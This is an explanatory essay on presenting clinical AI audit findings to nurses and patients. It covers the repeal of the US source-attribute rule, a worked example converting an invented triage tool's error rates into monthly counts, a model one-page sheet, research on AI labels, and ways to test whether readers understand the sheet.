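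The United States tried to give clinicians nationwide plain-language facts about AI. In late 2023, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) finalised a rule that *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) describes as the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records. Since January 2025, companies that supply a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, with certified record software have had to offer users 31 "source attributes", including who paid for the tool, what it is for, what data it was trained on and how well it performs.

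The rule was meant for ordinary users as well as specialists. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), users had to be able to get a plain-language description on the screen or through a link. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) urged clinicians to ask their managers and software developers to "show me the source attributes!" The Duke Institute for Health Innovation had already designed a "Model Facts" label for its sepsis model and adapted it to the new rule in *'Model Facts' v2 label for HTI-1 compliance*.

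By December 2025, ONC had proposed dropping the requirement. Its proposal (Federal Register, 2025) said there was no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed one attribute. Software developers had reported that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the attributes. ONC had estimated that better-informed choices of sepsis models could save up to $3 billion over ten years, but it had seen no evidence of such benefits. Developers also complained that the rule covered certified record software but not similar AI sold by many other companies. The rule probably would not have covered the invented tool either, which the clinic buys separately.

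The final rule came out on 28 October 2026 and takes effect on 28 December, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*. It removes both the source attributes and developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools, as Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains.

ONC's evidence was weak. Hospitals had no particular reason to publish whether anyone opened the attributes, so the lack of public evidence is a poor guide to how many people did. The developers' letter that ONC relied on dates from April 2025, less than four months after the requirement began, and developers bore the cost of complying. Still, supporters of the rule don't seem to have produced figures showing that clinicians used the attributes.

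Their better argument is that bedside clinicians were never the main readers. Nonalgorithmic reports that most public comments opposed the removal, and that some said the real readers were the hospital teams responsible for governance, purchasing and safety. These teams can study 31 facts before buying a tool and later compare the developer's promises with the results. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) argued for keeping the requirement and compared it to a nutrition label.

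The purchasing committee and the nurse should get different documents, because one that is valuable to the committee can be useless on a night shift. American hospitals that still want the 31 attributes will have to ask for them in their contracts. Nonalgorithmic recommends doing this for the original purchase and for every model update. The invented clinic could use the same list when it negotiates with the software company, then give its nurses only the answers they need.

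### Turning rates into counts

Suppose the audit found that the invented tool marks 5% of non-urgent messages, which is within the clinic's limit of 8%. The auditor could report a sensitivity of 96% and a false alarm rate of 5%, but few nurses could work out from these figures how often a mark is right. It is much easier to see in a table of the clinic's monthly messages:

| | Urgent | Not urgent | Total |
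|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 192 | 490 | 682 |
| Not marked | 8 | 9,310 | 9,318 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The auditor splits the 10,000 messages into 200 urgent ones and 9,800 others. The tool marks 192 of the urgent messages (96%) and 490 of the others (5%). Of the 682 messages it marks, 192 are urgent, or about 28 in every 100. It misses the other 8 urgent messages, or 4 in every 100 urgent ones.

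Counts like these, called natural frequencies, show how rare urgent messages are, which the two percentages do not. Bogucka and colleagues cite research showing that people who struggle with numbers understand risks better as frequencies, such as "3 out of 10", than as percentages. They also cite a study in which non-experts understood tables like this one better when the headings described the real situation and a flow chart showed the order in which to read the figures.

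The company might prefer to advertise the tool as "96% accurate". A nurse could easily take this to mean that 96 of every 100 marks are right, when only about 28 are. After a morning of false alarms, that nurse might decide the tool was broken and ignore its marks. Someone else might think the tool sorts 96% of all messages correctly. The real figure is 95%, and a tool that marked nothing would reach 98%. A patient who writes in a second language might assume the 96% applies to them, although in the test the tool caught only 87.5% of urgent messages from this group.

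Correct counts can mislead as well. In an average month, the tool misses about three urgent messages from second-language patients and about five from everyone else. A salesperson could truthfully claim that it misses fewer messages from second-language patients, but only because they send far fewer. The clinic should compare the number missed per 100 urgent messages, which is about 13 for second-language patients and about 3 for everyone else.

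The most dangerous figure to report is the share of unmarked messages that are not urgent, because it sounds the most reassuring. Of the 9,318 unmarked messages, 9,310 are not urgent, so the company could say that an unmarked message is safe to leave 99.9% of the time. A nurse who relied on this might postpone the unmarked messages on a busy day, and about eight patients a month could wait too long for help. Most messages aren't urgent to begin with, so the percentage would be high even if the tool worked poorly.

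The auditor can also express the uncertainty as a number of messages. The confidence interval for the tool's sensitivity runs from 93.1% to 97.7%, so the tool misses between about 5 and 14 of the 200 urgent messages in an average month. "About 8 a month, but the average could be anywhere from 5 to 14" is easier for a nurse to use than "96% (95% CI 93.1–97.7)". The count will also vary by chance from month to month, so the tool might miss 4 urgent messages in one month and 12 in the next without having changed.

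These counts apply only to this clinic, so another clinic would need its own page. If urgent messages made up 1% of that clinic's inbox instead of 2%, only about 16 of every 100 messages the tool marked there would be urgent, even with the same error rates.

### A one-page sheet for the invented clinic

The left column below contains the complete sheet for the nurses. The right column, which the clinic wouldn't print, shows whether each statement comes from the audit or from the medical director's decision. The whole example is invented, including the version number and dates.

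| Text of the sheet | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Inbox marking tool, version 2.4: information for nurses | The version that the auditor tested |
| The tool marks messages that may need a reply today, so that you can read them first. | The statement of intended use |
| It did not pass our test for urgent messages. We are using it for a limited time, under the rules on this page. | Criterion: at least 95% of urgent messages, judged by the lower end of the interval. Result: 96%, with a lower end of 93.1%. Fail |
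| Read every message on the day it arrives, marked or unmarked. Messages that arrive after closing count as the next day's. | Condition of release, because the tool failed that criterion |
| Never leave a message until tomorrow because it has no mark. | Condition of release: the tool may change only the reading order |
| Of every 100 urgent messages, the tool misses about 4. That is about 8 a month, but the average could be anywhere from 5 to 14. | Same criterion. Result: 12 of 300 missed, applied to 200 urgent messages a month |
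| Most marks are false alarms. Of every 100 marked messages, about 28 are urgent. | Criterion: at most 8% of non-urgent messages marked. Result: 5%. Pass |
| The tool works worse for patients who write in a second language. It misses about 13 of every 100 urgent messages from them, and about 3 of every 100 from everyone else. The first figure is rough, because the test included only 40 of their urgent messages. | No separate criterion. Results: 5 of 40 missed, and 7 of 260 |
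| Read these patients' unmarked messages straight after the marked ones. | Condition of release, because of the result for this group |
| If you are unsure about a message, ignore the marks and ask the duty doctor. | The clinic's own rule, with no test behind it |
| If the marks are missing or late, read the inbox in order of arrival and tell the practice manager. | The risk that the auditor examined by switching the tool off during a trial |
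| Write down every urgent message that the tool did not mark. If a patient may have come to harm, tell the practice manager at once. | Conditions for relying on the audit: 15 or more misses in a month lead to an investigation, and harm leads to suspension |
| An independent auditor tested the tool in January 2027. The clinic paid for the audit. The auditor did not examine how the company trained the language model or whether it stores messages securely. | The report's sections on scope, access and conflicts of interest |
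| Stop using the marks after 31 October 2027, or earlier if the company changes the tool or its language model, until you receive a new page. | The nine-month limit on the release, and the conditions under which the audit's conclusion lapses |
| Scan the code for the current status and the full results. | The auditor's web page |

The company would probably object to the third line, since a nurse who knows that the tool failed may pay less attention to its marks. That is a risk because most urgent messages do get a mark. The sheet reduces it by telling the nurse to use the marks to decide what to read first. Leaving out the failure would be worse, because reading every message takes hours each day, and a nurse who didn't know the reason for that rule might drop it first when the clinic was short of staff.

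Tracing the statements also shows which ones have no test result to support them. The advice to ask the duty doctor is sensible, but the auditor never measured whether it helps. If the left column contained a claim such as "the tool saves you time" and the right column was empty, the clinic should delete the claim or test it.

The auditor should check every figure against the report, and the medical director should approve the instructions. The company shouldn't write the sheet, since it has a reason to move the failed result to the bottom.

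Patients could see a shorter notice before they write a message:

> A computer program helps our nurses decide which messages to read first. A nurse reads every message the day it arrives, or the next day if it arrives after we close. The program sometimes misses urgent messages, more often when people write in a second language. If you need help today, please call us instead of writing.

The clinic should translate this notice into the languages its patients speak. Otherwise, the people most likely to need the warning may not understand it.

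### Studies of readers

The best recent experiment supports short documents. Bogucka and colleagues first held three focus groups with 12 people, including developers, compliance experts and members of the public, to design their Impact Assessment Card. The top of the card gives a system's purpose and its risk level under the AI Act. The card then lists the system's benefits, risks, safeguards and technical details, followed by where people can report a problem.

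They then tested the card on 235 people from the same three groups. The members of the public matched the US population in age, sex and race. Each participant received either the card or a full impact assessment report and wrote an email supporting or opposing a proposed AI system. In all three groups, participants with the card finished faster and wrote better emails. Most participants preferred the card, and members of the public liked it most.

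The higher speed is unsurprising, because a card takes less time to read than a report. The better emails are more impressive, because their writers had less material to work from. But writing an email about whether to adopt a system is closer to the medical director's job than to the nurse's. So the experiment is good evidence that a short document can help someone argue for or against an AI system, but much weaker evidence that a nurse with a sheet on the wall will handle an unmarked message correctly.

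Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Communication Gap*, interviewed 16 people about graded labels modelled on the EU's energy labels. The labels showed how well an image-recognition model performed and how much energy and time it used. The interviewees compared them with other descriptions of the model, including a research paper, a model card, a blog article and a table of results. They generally found the labels easier to understand. One compared the experience to shopping for a washing machine and called the label "very consumer-friendly, if what it says is true". Some interviewees, however, misread parts of the labels.

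Eleven of the 16 interviewees described themselves as engineers or AI experts, and only one was a beginner. The researchers invited people with no understanding of AI, but none applied. Five interviewees had worked with at least one of the researchers. The study therefore gives a fair idea of what technical staff want from a label, but very little idea of how a patient would interpret one.

Together with the American experience, these studies suggest that people prefer short documents when researchers provide them, but they don't show that people will look for one during a working day. The clinic could therefore go through the sheet with the nurses before they first use the tool.

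### The case against short labels

A label can simplify more than the clinic's sheet does, reducing the whole audit to a grade or a seal. If an outside body gave the invented tool a B, that grade would combine a good result for most patients with a poor one for second-language patients. The nurses wouldn't know whose messages to read first, or whether to guard against missed messages or false alarms.

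Energy labels avoid much of this trouble because a refrigerator uses about the same amount of electricity in any kitchen. An AI tool's errors can depend heavily on where people use it. Epic's updated sepsis model needed very different alert settings in different health systems, and what a mark means in the invented clinic depends on how many of its messages are urgent. A single grade for all buyers would omit what each most needs to know, which is how well the tool works in their own setting.

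Labels may also lead users to trust a system more than they should. Fischer and colleagues cite two studies of trust labels for AI. One found that the labels increased users' trust, and the other found no increase. More trust helps only if the system deserves it. If a tool had failed a criterion, even an accurate label would be harmful if it made nurses trust the tool more. Fischer's interviewees said their own trust depended partly on who issued the label, but they disagreed about whether companies should be able to certify themselves.

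Bogucka and colleagues describe an experiment in which non-experts found longer model cards harder to understand than a short one. However, the short card slightly reduced how trustworthy they considered the AI. Some readers may suspect, perhaps correctly, that a short document leaves something out.

### Linking short and long versions

The usual approach is to publish the same findings at several levels of detail. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* proposes a "nutrition label" that readers can trace to the measurements, test transcripts and reliability checks. Fischer and colleagues recommend interactive labels that readers can adjust to their needs. Staufer and colleagues' checklist for audit reports includes a summary for non-technical readers and clear definitions of key terms.

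The invented clinic could use three layers:

| Layer | Reader | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| A line above the inbox | A nurse at work | "Read every message today. The tool misses some urgent ones." |
| The one-page sheet | A nurse in training or in doubt | The full text above |
| The audit report | The medical director, other buyers, researchers | Methods, every result with its interval, and the gaps in the evidence |

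This arrangement is weak because many people never read past the first layer. The American rule allowed developers to put the source attributes behind a link, and ONC found no public evidence that any clinician had followed one. A company could therefore show a favorable summary on the screen, mention a failure only in the full report, and say that it had disclosed everything.

The clinic can prevent this by putting everything readers need to act safely in the layer they will certainly see. The deeper layers are for people who want to check the evidence. A nurse doesn't need to know how the auditor calculated a confidence interval, but must not have to scan a code to learn that the tool misses urgent messages.

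All the layers also have to change together. If the company updates the language model, the auditor can suspend the conclusion on the web page within minutes, but a printed sheet may stay on the wall for months. The sheet therefore has an end date and an instruction for what to do after a change. The practice manager should keep a list of where the copies are and replace them all at once.

### Testing the sheet on readers

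The people who write a sheet know what they meant, so they are poor judges of whether it is clear. EU law requires drug companies to consult patients on whether a medicine's leaflet is legible, clear and easy to use. The clinic can likewise consult nurses on the sheet before it releases the tool, preferably nurses who had no part in the audit.

Asking "Is this clear?" would reveal little, because people often say yes to be polite or because they haven't noticed their mistake. It is better to describe a situation and ask what the nurse would do:

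| Question | Correct answer | What a wrong answer would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| It's almost closing time and 30 unmarked messages are left. Can they wait until tomorrow? | No | The nurse trusts a missing mark |
| You open a marked message. Is it more likely to be urgent or not urgent? | Not urgent | The nurse has misread the figure for false alarms |
| Did the tool pass the clinic's test for urgent messages? | No | The nurse has taken the audit as an endorsement |
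| You have read all the marked messages. Whose do you read next? | Second-language patients' | The nurse has missed the extra rule for this group |
| Does the tool miss heart problems more often than infections? | You can't tell from the sheet | The nurse is reading in something that isn't there |
| The company updated the language model last night. Do you use the marks today? | No, not without a new page | The nurse thinks the audit covers every version |

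The fifth question draws on *Explained, yet misunderstood* (2025), an experiment with 427 human resources managers in Germany. The researchers showed them screens from a system that ranks job applicants, with either no explanation or one of three kinds. The managers then answered questions about the screens with "yes", "no" or "you can't tell". The last option helps identify readers who feel confident about something the page doesn't support. On the clinic's sheet, that would include a nurse who assumed the auditor had checked whether patients' messages were secure.

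The clinic should set a pass mark for the sheet before the test, as it did for the tool. It could require every nurse to answer the question about leftover messages correctly and allow an occasional mistake on the others. Nurses should keep the sheet in front of them during the test, since they can look at it at work. The tester should record how long each answer takes.

Even a small test is useful. If one nurse in five would misunderstand a sentence, a test with 10 nurses has about an 89% chance of catching at least one who does:

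1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

With only 5 nurses, the chance falls to about 67%. A small test also can't show that a misunderstanding is rare. If 20 nurses all answered a question correctly, up to about 14% of nurses in general might still get it wrong. A clinic with few nurses could ask colleagues at other clinics to take part.

The test might well reveal a gap in the invented sheet, which has an instruction for nurses to read unmarked messages from second-language patients early but no way to recognise those patients. Some nurses would look for spelling mistakes, so they would miss second-language patients who write well and wrongly include native speakers who type badly. The clinic could fix this by having its software list patients whose records show another first language. It would then have to change the sentence on the sheet and test the new version on people who hadn't seen the old one.

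Correct answers don't guarantee correct behaviour, so the clinic should also test the sheet in a practice session with the tool. Some nurses could work through an inbox of old messages after reading the sheet, and others after the company's usual introduction. The auditor would count how many messages each group left unread and how long the unmarked urgent ones waited. If the nurses with the sheet knew the rule but still left messages unread, rewriting the sheet wouldn't help. They might have too many messages to read in a day, in which case the medical director would have to find more staff or withdraw the tool.
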